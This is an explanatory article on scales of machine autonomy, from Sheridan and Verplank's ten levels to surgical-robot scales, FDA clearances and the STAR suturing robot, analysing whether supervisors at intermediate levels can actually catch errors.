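# Levels of machine autonomy and whether the intermediate levels keep humans in control

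## How scales of machine autonomy grade human supervision

A level of autonomy is a grade on a scale that describes how a machine and the person supervising it divide the work. The person does everything at the bottom of the scale, and the machine works without supervision at the top. Engineers have drawn up such scales for undersea robots, cars, surgical robots and software, and people who build or regulate machines use them as shorthand for how much human control remains.

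At the intermediate levels, the machine plans or acts by itself, but a person must approve its plans, watch it work or stand ready to take over. This arrangement is appealing because the machine supplies speed and precision while the person supplies a check. The check is real only if the person would notice a bad plan or action in time and could still change the outcome. A machine's level on the scale does not settle whether either condition is met.

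### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

One of the earliest scales came out of a practical problem. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, and especially of their mechanical arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed alone. The workable arrangement lay in between, with a computer handling short stretches of work under the eye of a human operator. Sheridan and Verplank graded the possible arrangements from 1 to 10. Later authors usually reprint the scale in a shortened form, which runs roughly like this:

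| Level | What the machine does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or ignoring it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time | Vetoing in time |
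| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Reacting afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking, then reacting |
| 9 | Acts, and itself selects what to report | Reacting to whatever it reports |
| 10 | Acts without reference to the person | Nothing |

Up to level 4, a suggestion has no effect if the person ignores it. At level 5, the machine carries out its own proposal once the person approves it. This is an approval gate, a point at which the machine stops until a person accepts, changes or refuses what it proposes.

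When nobody is paying attention, a level 5 machine waits and a level 6 machine goes ahead, so the step between them is larger than it looks. From level 7 upwards, the supervisor learns of an action only after it is over, if at all, and so can repair the damage or prevent a repeat but cannot stop the action.

Newer scales, such as those proposed for surgical robots and for driving, keep these thresholds but number them differently. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, does the same with a five-level scale for AI systems that write, defend and attack software. At L2, a person approves each action. At L3, the person sets limits in advance, the machine acts freely within them, and the person can halt it and checks a sample of its actions afterwards. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion for choosing between levels. Blocking a suspicious network address for a limited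 time can be done at L3 because the block expires by itself, while merging machine-written code that controls who may log in belongs at L2. Ghanem argues that most disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether people mean L2 or L3.

### Four stages of a task

A single number doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

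*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient with a possible bleed in the brain. A scanner collects the images. Software analyses them, highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. A radiologist or emergency doctor decides what to do, and if the patient needs an operation, a surgeon can perform it by hand. The first two stages are highly automated and the last two are manual. A drug pump reverses this pattern. A doctor makes the diagnosis and sets the dose, and the pump then delivers the drug for hours without anyone touching it.

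Saying that a doctor decides how to treat the patient with the suspected bleed is true but a little misleading. If the software fails to highlight the bleed, and a busy doctor looks mainly at the areas the software has highlighted, the doctor chooses freely but on faulty information. Manual control at one stage gives only limited protection against errors from the stage before. A description of a system as "level 5" or "human-approved" therefore also needs to include who or what prepared the evidence on which the person bases the approval.

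### What "in control" can mean

People may call a machine "human-controlled" when a person chooses the plan, approves a plan the machine has made, watches the machine carry the plan out, or takes over when something goes wrong. These four jobs require different abilities, and a person can do one without doing the others.

People who choose a plan have to compare alternatives, but those who approve one usually see a single proposal and judge whether it is good enough, so they can miss a better plan that the machine did not display. Approval has the large advantage that the machine does not act until the person decides, so the person can, at least in principle, take as long as the judgement needs.

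A person watching a machine has to work at its pace. The job also tends to be dull, because a good machine gives the watcher nothing to do for long periods. The watcher must still maintain situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A person can have the first part without the others. For example, the operator of a surgical robot might see the instrument moving left and not realise that it is heading for an artery.

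In a takeover, a person resumes a task that the machine was doing. This requires situation awareness, as well as manual skill, which the person may not have practised for some time. Gaube and colleagues rank takeover as the least demanding form of effective oversight. Above it they place detecting errors, and above that "synergy", in which the person and the machine together do better than either would alone. The ranking is reasonable where the machine stops or sounds an alarm when it reaches the limit of its competence. Where it fails silently, the person has to detect the error and then take over in whatever time is left, which is harder than either task alone.

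People can also exercise control before the machine starts. The University of York separates overriding a system in operation from assessing beforehand whether it is safe, legal and well enough understood to use. Ghanem's L3 relies heavily on the earlier kind of control, because the important human decision at that level is setting the limits. Such control can work well for fast machines. But a person who only set the limits last month is not checking today's plan, so an account of a system that treats both kinds of control as the same will overstate the supervision.

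### What a supervisor needs

Effective oversight means that the supervisor notices serious errors often enough, and soon enough, to change what happens. The supervisor needs relevant information, the competence to judge it, enough time, and the power to refuse. A refusal must also change the outcome.

Researchers who list the requirements for effective supervision mostly agree, though they divide them differently. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions. "Epistemic access" means having the information and competence to recognize the risk and what would reduce it. "Causal power" means being able to make a relevant difference. The other two, self-control and fitting intentions, concern the supervisor's own state. Someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles may have good screens and a working stop button, and still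 fail because the work is too uneventful for anyone to stay attentive. A supervisor may also see the problem but have a reason not to act. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who must file a report after every override may choose not to override.

The last of the five requirements is the easiest to overlook, because an interface can have a "refuse" button that does very little. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options" and give a broken stop button as an example. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes software approval steps that record a click but could not have changed the action that follows. It proposes tracing an action through the whole system. This audit checks that a refusal blocks every route to the same result and that an action which changes after approval needs a new approval, and the author's own approval queue failed it.

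Too little time undermines several requirements at once. A supervisor with a few seconds to respond cannot take in the evidence, and a veto cannot be used in practice if the window for it is short enough. A long queue has much the same effect, since a supervisor who must make fifty careful decisions an hour has little more than a minute for each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names speed, complexity and the number of decisions as the pressures that undermine direct review, and concludes that approval becomes "largely formal" when the supervisor lacks usable evidence, time, authority or a means of changing the result. Such approval is nominal, meaning that outcomes would be about the same without it.

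Official policy has often assumed that these demanding conditions are met. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, in 2022 Green compared 41 government policies on oversight with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions the policies gave them. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no real ability to do so.

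Even a well-equipped supervisor is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking or to miss what the machine fails to report. In a definition quoted by Sterz and colleagues, people use the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". When a machine is nearly always right, turning to other work can be a sensible use of time rather than laziness, but the supervisor may then miss the machine's rare errors. Anchoring is a related problem. For example, a judge who has already seen a computer's "high risk" score for a defendant will tend to notice the facts that fit it. Supervisors can counter this by recording their own judgement before they see the machine's, and Ghanem makes this a condition of approval at L2.

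### Counting the errors that pass

Supervisors' own reports are weak evidence of how well they supervise. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI coding agents, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people believe they were. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to look for evidence beyond the agent's first output. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed a defect that the researchers had planted, which a person can fail to do despite being confident and opening every file.

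The same idea gives a yardstick for any supervised machine. The catch rate is the share of seriously wrong plans or actions that the supervisor notices and stops. If a share p of the machine's plans is seriously wrong, and the catch rate is d, then the share of all plans that are wrong and go ahead anyway is

p × (1 − d).

Suppose a machine produces 1,000 plans and 20 of them (2%) are seriously wrong. A supervisor with a catch rate of 0.9 stops 18 of these and lets 2 pass. If the catch rate is 0.3, 14 pass, and if it is zero, all 20 pass.

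The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong plans that a supervisor both notices and stops. A supervisor who notices 90% of wrong plans but can stop only a third of those in time has a catch rate of 0.3.

Supervisors also refuse good plans. Let them refuse 1% of the 980 good ones, which is about 10:

| Catch rate | Wrong plans stopped | Wrong plans that pass | Good plans refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
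| 0.9 | 18 | 2 | about 10 | 97.2% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 14 | about 10 | 98.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 20 | about 10 | 99.0% |

The number of errors that get through varies tenfold, while the approval rate moves by less than two percentage points. A careful supervisor of a good machine will approve nearly everything, so an approval rate of 98 or 99% does not prove that nobody is really checking, although critics of human oversight sometimes cite it as proof. Nor does it show that the checking works. The approval rate is 98.0% both when the error rate is 1% and the supervisor catches every error, and when the error rate is 2% and the supervisor catches half, but in the second case 10 wrong plans pass.

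An approval rate of exactly 100% is stronger evidence that a supervisor is not reviewing. Ghanem's rule is that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known, non-zero error rate is not reviewing its work. The rule holds for long runs but is less reliable for short ones. If 2% of plans are bad, a supervisor who catches 90% of the bad plans and never refuses a good one has about a one in six chance of approving 100 plans in a row.

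The catch rate also has a weakness, since a supervisor who refuses every plan scores a perfect 1 but makes the machine useless. A supervisor who refuses 1% of plans at random, without reading any, will catch 1% of the wrong ones. The catch rate therefore needs to be reported with the rate of refusing good plans. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight this way, as a problem of signal detection, the branch of psychology that studies how people tell a real signal from noise. The supervisor adds something only by refusing wrong plans more often than good ones.

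Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which plans were wrong, so the usual method is to plant faults and count how many the supervisor finds. Ghanem recommends doing this regularly, but explains that the result may be too high, because the machine may go wrong in the same cases where people find errors hard to see. The formula p × (1 − d) is exact when d is the catch rate for the machine's own errors. If d comes from planted faults, the true escape rate is the average error rate times the average miss rate, plus a covariance that is positive when the same cases are hard for both the machine and the supervisor.

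For example, suppose 500 of the 1,000 plans are easy cases, in which the machine makes no errors and the supervisor would miss none. In the other 500, the machine is wrong 4% of the time and the supervisor misses 20% of errors. The supervisor would catch 90% of faults planted evenly across all the cases, and the overall error rate is 2%, so the simple sum gives 2 missed errors. In fact, all 20 errors fall in the hard cases, and the supervisor misses 4 of them.

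Ghanem cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem expects a person's misses to coincide with the machine's errors more often when the person sees the machine's verdict first, but the paper contains no experiment to test this hypothesis.

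Automation bias can also make d depend on p over time. If an update halves the machine's error rate from 2% to 1%, but the supervisor, finding less to correct, slips from a catch rate of 0.9 to 0.3, the errors that pass rise from 2 to 7 per 1,000 plans. A better machine therefore does not guarantee a safer combination. The numbers here are invented, and experiments would have to measure how far real supervisors slip.

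### How much a run without errors proves

Reports on new machines often describe a handful of trials in which nothing went wrong. So few trials set only a loose upper limit on how often the machine fails.

If a system fails with probability q on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%. At any higher failure rate, a clean run would have been a surprise. Solving for q gives

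q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which for large n is close to 3/n.

| Trials without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Ten clean trials are thus compatible with a machine that fails one time in four. Other evidence may make such a high failure rate unlikely, but the ten trials alone do not rule it out. Getting the bound below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The calculation also assumes that later use resembles the trials, so a bound from trials on healthy tissue or empty roads applies only to those conditions.

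Where a person supervised the run, the bound covers the machine and the supervisor together. A clean record could mean that the machine made no serious errors, or that it made several and the supervisor stopped them all, and the difference matters to anyone thinking of removing the supervisor. If the machine made no errors, the run provides no evidence about the supervisor's catch rate. Even a long run may contain few errors to catch. Over 1,000 plans with an error rate of 2%, a supervisor who stopped all 20 wrong plans would have a flawless record, but the same arithmetic, applied to those 20, would show only that the catch rate was probably above 86%.

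## The six levels proposed for surgical robots

The car industry already had a standard scale of driving automation when Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed one for machines that treat patients, including surgical robots and artificial limbs. They offered it to start a discussion. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, still treats it as the field's main reference point.

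| Level | Name | What the robot does | Yang and colleagues' example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | Follows the user's commands | A remote-controlled surgical robot, even if it scales the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1 | Robot assistance | Guides or supports a movement that the person controls throughout | "Virtual fixtures", which constrain where a surgeon can move the tool |
| 2 | Task autonomy | Performs a specific task that the person starts | Sewing a row of stitches where the surgeon has indicated |
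| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Draws up strategies, from which the person selects one, or approves the robot's own choice | An artificial leg that senses its wearer's wish to move |
| 4 | High autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5 | Full autonomy | Performs an entire operation with no human needed | A robotic surgeon, which they considered science fiction |

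### From continuous to discrete control

At Level 1, the surgeon still moves the tool. With a virtual fixture, the robot resists when the tool nears forbidden tissue, or guides it along a chosen path. The tool stops when the surgeon does. Yang and colleagues call this continuous control.

Control becomes discrete at Level 2. The surgeon gives an instruction, and the robot then works by itself until it finishes or somebody interrupts it. For stitching, Yang and colleagues cite STAR, an experimental robot that sews intestine while the surgeon watches and steps in when necessary.

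When a surgeon's mind wanders at Level 1, the work therefore tends to slow down or stop, but at Level 2 it continues. At Level 2 the surgeon also has to recognise an error by watching, without feeling it through the hands, and then interrupt a movement already under way.

At Level 3, the robot plans how to do the task and then does it. Before it starts, a person must either choose from several strategies or approve one the robot has selected. Yang and colleagues say a surgical robot at this level can then perform the task "without close oversight". They do not specify whether the surgeon must still watch, or how closely.

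The example of the artificial leg doesn't help much. The leg adjusts itself without its wearer's direct attention, so nobody approves the adjustments in the ordinary sense. That may be acceptable for a leg, because the wearer will usually feel a bad step straight away. But a patient under anaesthetic can't feel a robot's error, so the surgeon has to find it by other means.

### Is the physician still in control?

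Yang and colleagues claim that at Levels 1 to 4 the treating physician is "still in control to a significant extent". Their reason is that the robot essentially does what the physician commands, with varying amounts of detail left to the machine.

This is clearly true of Level 1 and mostly true of Level 2, where the surgeon decides which task the robot does and where, and watches the robot do it. At Level 3 it depends on the quality of the approval and on whether anyone watches afterwards. At Level 4 the stated reason no longer fits, because a robot that makes medical decisions is doing more than filling in the details of a command. The supervising doctor controls those decisions only by noticing the bad ones in time. Yang and colleagues expect human oversight to decrease and the risk of harmful malfunctions to increase as autonomy rises.

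At Level 3, a robot can draw up a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly, and a surgeon's approval beforehand can catch only the bad plans. The definition of Level 3 fits whether or not the surgeon then watches the robot operate. Suppose, for illustration, that in 1,000 operations the robot draws up a seriously wrong plan 10 times and carries out a good plan badly another 10 times. A surgeon who checks the plans and watches the operations, catching 90% of each kind of error, lets 2 through. A surgeon who checks the plans just as carefully but then turns to other work lets 11 through: 1 bad plan and all 10 failures of execution.

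### Haidegger's scale and the four functions

Tamás Haidegger, an engineer at Óbuda University in Budapest, adapted the six levels to the vocabulary of technical standards. In the abstract of *Level of Autonomy for surgical robotics* (2019), he argued that accepted standards had helped other heavily regulated fields adopt new technology safely, and that surgical robotics lacked them.

*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) lists Level 3 under a new name, "supervised autonomy", and with a stricter requirement. The robot may complete large sections of an operation, but a person must supervise all its actions. Haidegger's definition simply assumes that this person has situation awareness.

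At Haidegger's Level 4, a robot carries out a complete procedure from a plan a person has approved. *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* (2023) defines the level the same way. During the operation the surgeon can only press an emergency stop, and the robot must be able to finish the task even if the surgeon does not respond to a request for help.

Engineers also have a way of describing autonomy without a ladder. IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report of 2017 from the international standards bodies, defines a "degree of autonomy" for medical equipment. According to Nagy and Haidegger, the term had been in the standard vocabulary for robots since 1994 without a proper definition. The technical report recommends describing a system by four functions:

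- generating options for what to do
- selecting one of them
- executing it
- monitoring what happens.

A person, a machine or both together can perform each function. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) applies the scheme to a proposed surgical assistant at Levels 2 to 3. Its description of who does what is far more useful for assessing oversight than the level numbers. The assistant generates small-scale movement goals, monitors the tissue and tools, and executes limited manoeuvres. The surgeon selects whole tasks, while the assistant may choose among minor options within safety limits approved in advance. The surgeon can override the assistant at any time.

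Much of this information disappears when the four functions become one number. On Haidegger's scale, as *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* explains it, each function gets a score from 0 (fully manual) to 1 (fully autonomous), and the overall level is the normalised sum. If the functions count equally, that is

A = (g + s + e + m) / 4,

where g, s, e and m are the scores for generating, selecting, executing and monitoring.

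A robot that draws up the options and carries out the one the surgeon selects, while the surgeon monitors it, scores (1 + 0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. A robot that carries out the surgeon's own plan and monitors itself scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4, which is also 0.5. The surgeon chooses or makes the plan in both cases, but nobody watches the second robot cut.

*Autonomous Navigation for Robot-assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* also objects that a single level for a whole operation hides differences between its parts. An operation consists of phases, steps and single gestures, and a robot may do some of these alone and others under close control. The review therefore favors grading the steps first and working up to the whole operation.

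### The LASR scale, and where approval falls

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (2024), Lee, Baker and colleagues combined these earlier schemes with comments from surgeons to create the Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics (LASR). They criticised the IEC report for concentrating on technical measures and neglecting how surgeons and robots work together.

LASR reserves Level 0 for operations without a robot, so remote-controlled robots move up to Level 1. At Level 3, the robot proposes strategies for a particular patient, the surgeon selects or revises one, and the robot carries it out. At Level 4, the robot selects the best plan and the surgeon only approves it. The surgeon then supervises and may intervene, but the robot must be able to finish alone.

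The three scales therefore give different numbers to the same arrangement:

| Arrangement | Yang and colleagues | Haidegger | LASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon moves the instruments by remote control | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The robot performs one task that the surgeon has specified, and the surgeon watches | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The robot selects a plan for the whole operation, the surgeon approves it, and the robot carries it out | 3 | 4 | 4 |

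The disagreement in the last row matters most for oversight, because "the surgeon approved the plan" can describe a Level 3 robot to one reader and a Level 4 robot to another. LASR at least assigns one level when the surgeon chooses among several strategies and a different level when the surgeon approves the one the robot recommends.

### One kind of robot at several levels

Authors also disagree about the level of particular machines. Some robots mill bone for a joint implant according to a plan the surgeon has approved. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, put one of these, ROBODOC, at Level 2, while Lee and colleagues put another, TSolution One, at Level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, describe bone milling as a Level 4 action. Dental robots that cut the jawbone for an implant work similarly,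 and *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* places them at Level 2.

These authors are grading different things, and none has made an obvious mistake. Ficuciello and colleagues look at the task, which a person has assigned and supervises. Lee and colleagues grade a robot by its most advanced ability, and TSolution One's software also designs a plan for the individual patient. Gumbs and colleagues focus on the fact that the machine, rather than a surgeon's hand, removes the tissue. They put laser eye surgery at Level 4 for the same reason, and say that heart pacemakers work at Level 5 "in all but name".

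This stems from a dispute about what autonomy is. In *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues distinguish "automatic" machines, which behave predictably and make only small adjustments, from "autonomous" ones, which can change their plans when conditions change. Gumbs and colleagues accept that the robots they describe follow a program and have not learned what to do, but still count them as autonomous. The distinction has some value for a supervisor, because it is easier to spot a departure from a fixed path than to judge whether a new path is good.

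Researchers disagree even about the general state of the field. Attanasio and colleagues wrote that commercial surgical robots were "solidly resting at Level-0". Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *A human in the loop in surgery automation*, said that most surgical robots were at Level 3. Lee and colleagues later found that most of the American ones were at Level 1. The disagreement between Levels 0 and 1 is largely a matter of definition, as the table above shows. The claim about Level 3 is harder to explain, and Lee and colleagues' robot-by-robot count is much better evidence.

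A level is therefore a poor measure of oversight. It means little unless the reader knows which scale it comes from. Even then, it may not show whether the surgeon saw alternatives before approving a plan, watched the robot work, or could have stopped it in time.

A robot's level also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. On the LASR scale, a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants is at Level 3, while AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water, is at Level 2. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure. Nagy and Haidegger propose reporting two more grades alongside the level of autonomy, one for the difficulty of the task and one for that of the surroundings. Moving pegs on a training board and stopping a sudden bleed could then have the same level of autonomy but different grades for difficulty.

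### What the FDA has cleared

Lee and colleagues used LASR to find out how autonomous the robots on the American market were. They searched databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, for robots cleared from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records, examined 6,445 full reports and identified 49 separate robots. Fifteen of these were first cleared before 2015 and cleared again during the period for new capabilities.

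| LASR level | Robots | Robots with clinical test data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – |
| Total | 49 | 19 |

The three Level 3 robots mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair. The FDA first cleared two of them in 2011 and the third in 2015, so Level 3 robots, as this scale defines them, are not new. The newer robots with automated functions were at Level 2.

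The highest levels contain so few robots that reclassifying one can noticeably change the counts. If TSolution One belongs at Level 2, where Ficuciello and colleagues put a similar machine, the Level 3 group shrinks by a third.

Thirty of the 49 robots had no clinical test data, partly because 44 of the 49 reached the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows, usually by non-clinical tests, that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which many small steps of this kind add up to a device very unlike the original. Where clinical data exist, they describe how patients fared with a robot and a surgeon together, but not what share of the robot's errors the surgeon caught.

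The FDA describes surgical robots differently. Its 2015 discussion paper, *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices*, used that name for machines that let a surgeon control instruments through small incisions. Its public guide, *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, explains that such a device "is not actually a robot" because it can operate on a patient only while a person directly controls it. Lee and colleagues take the agency to mean that no surgical robot it has cleared has any autonomy.

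The FDA's own records do not fit so broad a statement. Its *Product Classification* entry for bone-milling systems describes robotic tools that carry out surgical movements "under user supervision", and supervising a movement is not the same as controlling it directly. (The entry also assigns these systems to Class 2, which is a grade of risk and has nothing to do with Level 2.)

Part of the conflict disappears if the public guide's statement is applied only to the devices the guide covers, which are keyhole-surgery systems that the surgeon controls from a console. Bone-milling robots belong to a separate product class. Read this way, the statement is accurate for most console robots. Senhance, a console system, is a borderline case. The FDA used the same "not actually a robot" wording when it announced the system's clearance, but Lee and colleagues place it at Level 2 and list automated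 camera control among its features. The FDA could fairly answer that moving a camera is not performing surgery.

The agency's guide still contained the sentence in April 2026, so its position has not visibly changed. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, still relies on the figures for 2015 to 2023, which leave out robots cleared since then. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, another 2026 review, repeats the percentages but describes the Level 3 robots as able to suture or manipulate tissue by themselves. None of the three robots that Lee and colleagues put at Level 3 is a suturing robot. The review's definition of Level 3 also omits the surgeon's choice of a plan, the main safeguard at that level.

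Manufacturers have a financial reason to care about these labels. Yang and colleagues cite a survey in which bringing a device to market through 510(k) cost about $31 million on average, compared with $94 million for the stricter route that the FDA reserves for high-risk devices. Clearance through 510(k) took an average of 10 months from first filing. The stricter route took 54 months, but that figure covers more of the process, from first communication to market. Yang and colleagues expected that some future robots might have to take the stricter route.

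A robot's level of autonomy also bears on who is responsible. According to Attanasio and colleagues, the surgeon's complete control over a remote-controlled robot has allowed Intuitive Surgical, maker of the widely used da Vinci robot, to argue that the surgeon bears all responsibility unless the machine breaks down. In *On Healthcare Robots*, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch (2021) call for universal standards for autonomy levels, partly to clarify who is responsible for what.

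### Humanoid robots in the headlines

In July 2026, ABC News reported on an experiment at the University of California San Diego (*Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026). One humanoid robot led an operation to remove a pig's gallbladder, with a surgeon assisting, and a pair of humanoids completed another. A reader could easily take these operations for Level 4 or 5.

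Surgeons were operating the robots by remote control, and ABC's own photo caption describes the machines as "guided by surgeons". That puts them at Level 0 on Yang and colleagues' scale and Level 1 on LASR, the same as an ordinary console robot. Their humanoid bodies were new and took up less space than many surgical robots. The researchers hope to use them on ships or in villages.

The machines used in laser eye surgery look like clinic equipment, but they do far more of the cutting by themselves than the humanoids did. Once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye, the lasers cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence.

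### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 gave the example of a person who is in the loop but contributes no judgement, because they press a fire button every time a light comes on and have no other information.

Ficuciello and colleagues apply this idea to surgery. They accept Yang and colleagues' principle that the physician should remain in control to a significant extent, and work out what that would require at each level. They rule out "perfunctory validation", their term for nominal approval, in which the surgeon lacks the time or the grounds for an informed judgement.

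At Level 1, the surgeon must be able to override a virtual fixture, because the robot may be resisting a movement the surgeon intends. The surgeon must also check the fixture more often if software learned where to put it than if a colleague drew it. At Level 2, how closely the surgeon must watch depends on the tissue. Bone is rigid and stays where the scan shows it, but intestine shifts with breathing and blood flow, so a surgeon watching STAR has to be more vigilant than one watching ROBODOC. At Level 3, the surgeon must understand why the robot proposes a strategy, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that robots may need to explain their plans, especially if they come to learn from operations performed by other robots instead of by humans.

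One reason to automate the joining of tiny blood vessels in microsurgery is that few surgeons can do it well, and a robot could let less experienced surgeons offer the operation. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong, those surgeons cannot supervise it effectively. Ficuciello and colleagues ask whether special training could solve this problem, but leave the question open.

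They also admit that human control can harm the patient, because in a severe bleed a robot might act faster than a surgeon could approve a plan. They consider letting the robot proceed unless the surgeon vetoes it within a short time, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. For some emergencies, they propose a new level between 3 and 4 on the surgical scale, at which a robot would plan and carry out a limited task without anyone's permission. No robot had reached that level when they wrote.

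Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues object to the assumption that oversight must shrink as robots become more capable. They think the surgeon performs less of the operation but supervises more, because a surgeon who no longer cuts has to watch the robot cut. They also doubt that hospitals could keep highly automated surgery safe with less oversight than before.

This fairly corrects anyone who equates autonomy with a lack of supervision. However, it concerns how much of the surgeon's job is oversight, and surgeons could catch a smaller share of errors even as they spend more of their time overseeing. A surgeon who watches for the whole operation may notice fewer errors than one who is holding the instrument. Neither Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues nor Ficuciello and colleagues measured how many errors surgeons catch.

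When several parties share supervision, it may also be unclear who should have caught a given error. In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (2022), Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues expect the surgeon, the support staff and the robot to share oversight, with the manufacturer involved through the robot. *The robotic PIANO* (Marano, Barone and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework, so far untested, in which a surgical team would specify who may start an automated function, veto it, take over from it and rescue the patient if it fails.

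In the interviews for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot performed the surgical actions, and participants wanted the surgeon to intervene if necessary. With a robot at Haidegger's Level 4, however, the surgeon could stand beside the patient for the whole operation and have no means of intervening except the emergency stop.

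## STAR: a robot that sews intestine from plans a person approves

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, sews together the cut ends of a bowel. Yang and colleagues cited an early version as their example of Level 2. A later version also offers the operator a choice of plans, which is typical of Level 3. Its developers counted how often a person had to correct the robot, so their results cover some of the supervisor's work as well as the robot's.

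### Joining two ends of bowel

Surgeons call the task anastomosis, and they perform it more than a million times a year in the United States. EEDesignIt's *STAR* explains that the join can leak or bleed if the stitches are too far apart or too loose, and that stitches too close or too tight strangle the tissue. The robot's developers, cited in Medical Xpress' *Scientists program robot for 'soft tissue' surgery* (2016), put the rate of complications such as leaks at nearly 20% in colorectal surgery and 25 to 30% in abdominal surgery. A serious leak raises the patient's risk of death three- to tenfold, according to Peter Kim, the surgeon who led the project at Children's National in Washington.

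Sewing intestine suits a robot in that it takes many similar stitches that should be evenly spaced. But intestine, unlike bone, moves with each breath and changes shape with each stitch, so a plan made before the operation would soon be out of date. STAR therefore has to plan during the operation, which is also when a person has to judge and approve the plan.

### The 2016 system

*Supervised autonomous robotic soft tissue surgery* (Shademan, Decker and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version of STAR to operate on live animals, in open surgery. Surgeons cut a pig's bowel, lifted it out of the abdomen and tied it to a ring, which kept it fairly still. The team dabbed fluorescent glue on the edges of the tissue, and a near-infrared camera tracked the dabs even when blood covered them. A second camera measured depth. According to Vision Systems Design's *Smart robot performs vision-assisted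 surgery*, software then fitted a line through the dabs and calculated the number and spacing of the stitches along it. The robot arm held a commercial suturing tool that drives a curved needle through the tissue.

The team compared STAR with five surgeons, who sewed by hand in open surgery, by hand through keyhole incisions, and with a remote-controlled robot. STAR spaced its stitches more evenly, and its joins withstood nearly twice as much pressure as the hand-sewn ones, according to Scientific American's *Robot Surgeon Successfully Sews Pig Intestine*. The number of misplaced needles did not differ significantly between the methods. STAR was slower, taking 35 to 57 minutes compared with 8 for open surgery by hand. Children's National's *Supervised autonomous in vivo robotic surgery on soft tissues is feasible* reports that all four pigs in the live-animal tests survived without complications.

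People double-checked the location of each stitch and handled the thread throughout. Reports agree that STAR worked alone about 60% of the time, but they differ on what the 60% refers to. Strickland, in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First*, wrote that the researchers intervened in about 40% of trials and that STAR did the whole job alone in the others. Scientific American applied the 60% to the experiment as a whole, and Kim, quoted by EEDesignIt, applied it to the operation. The team's later paper, *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022), gives the most exact figure, reporting that the earlier robot completed 57.8% of its stitches without adjustment.

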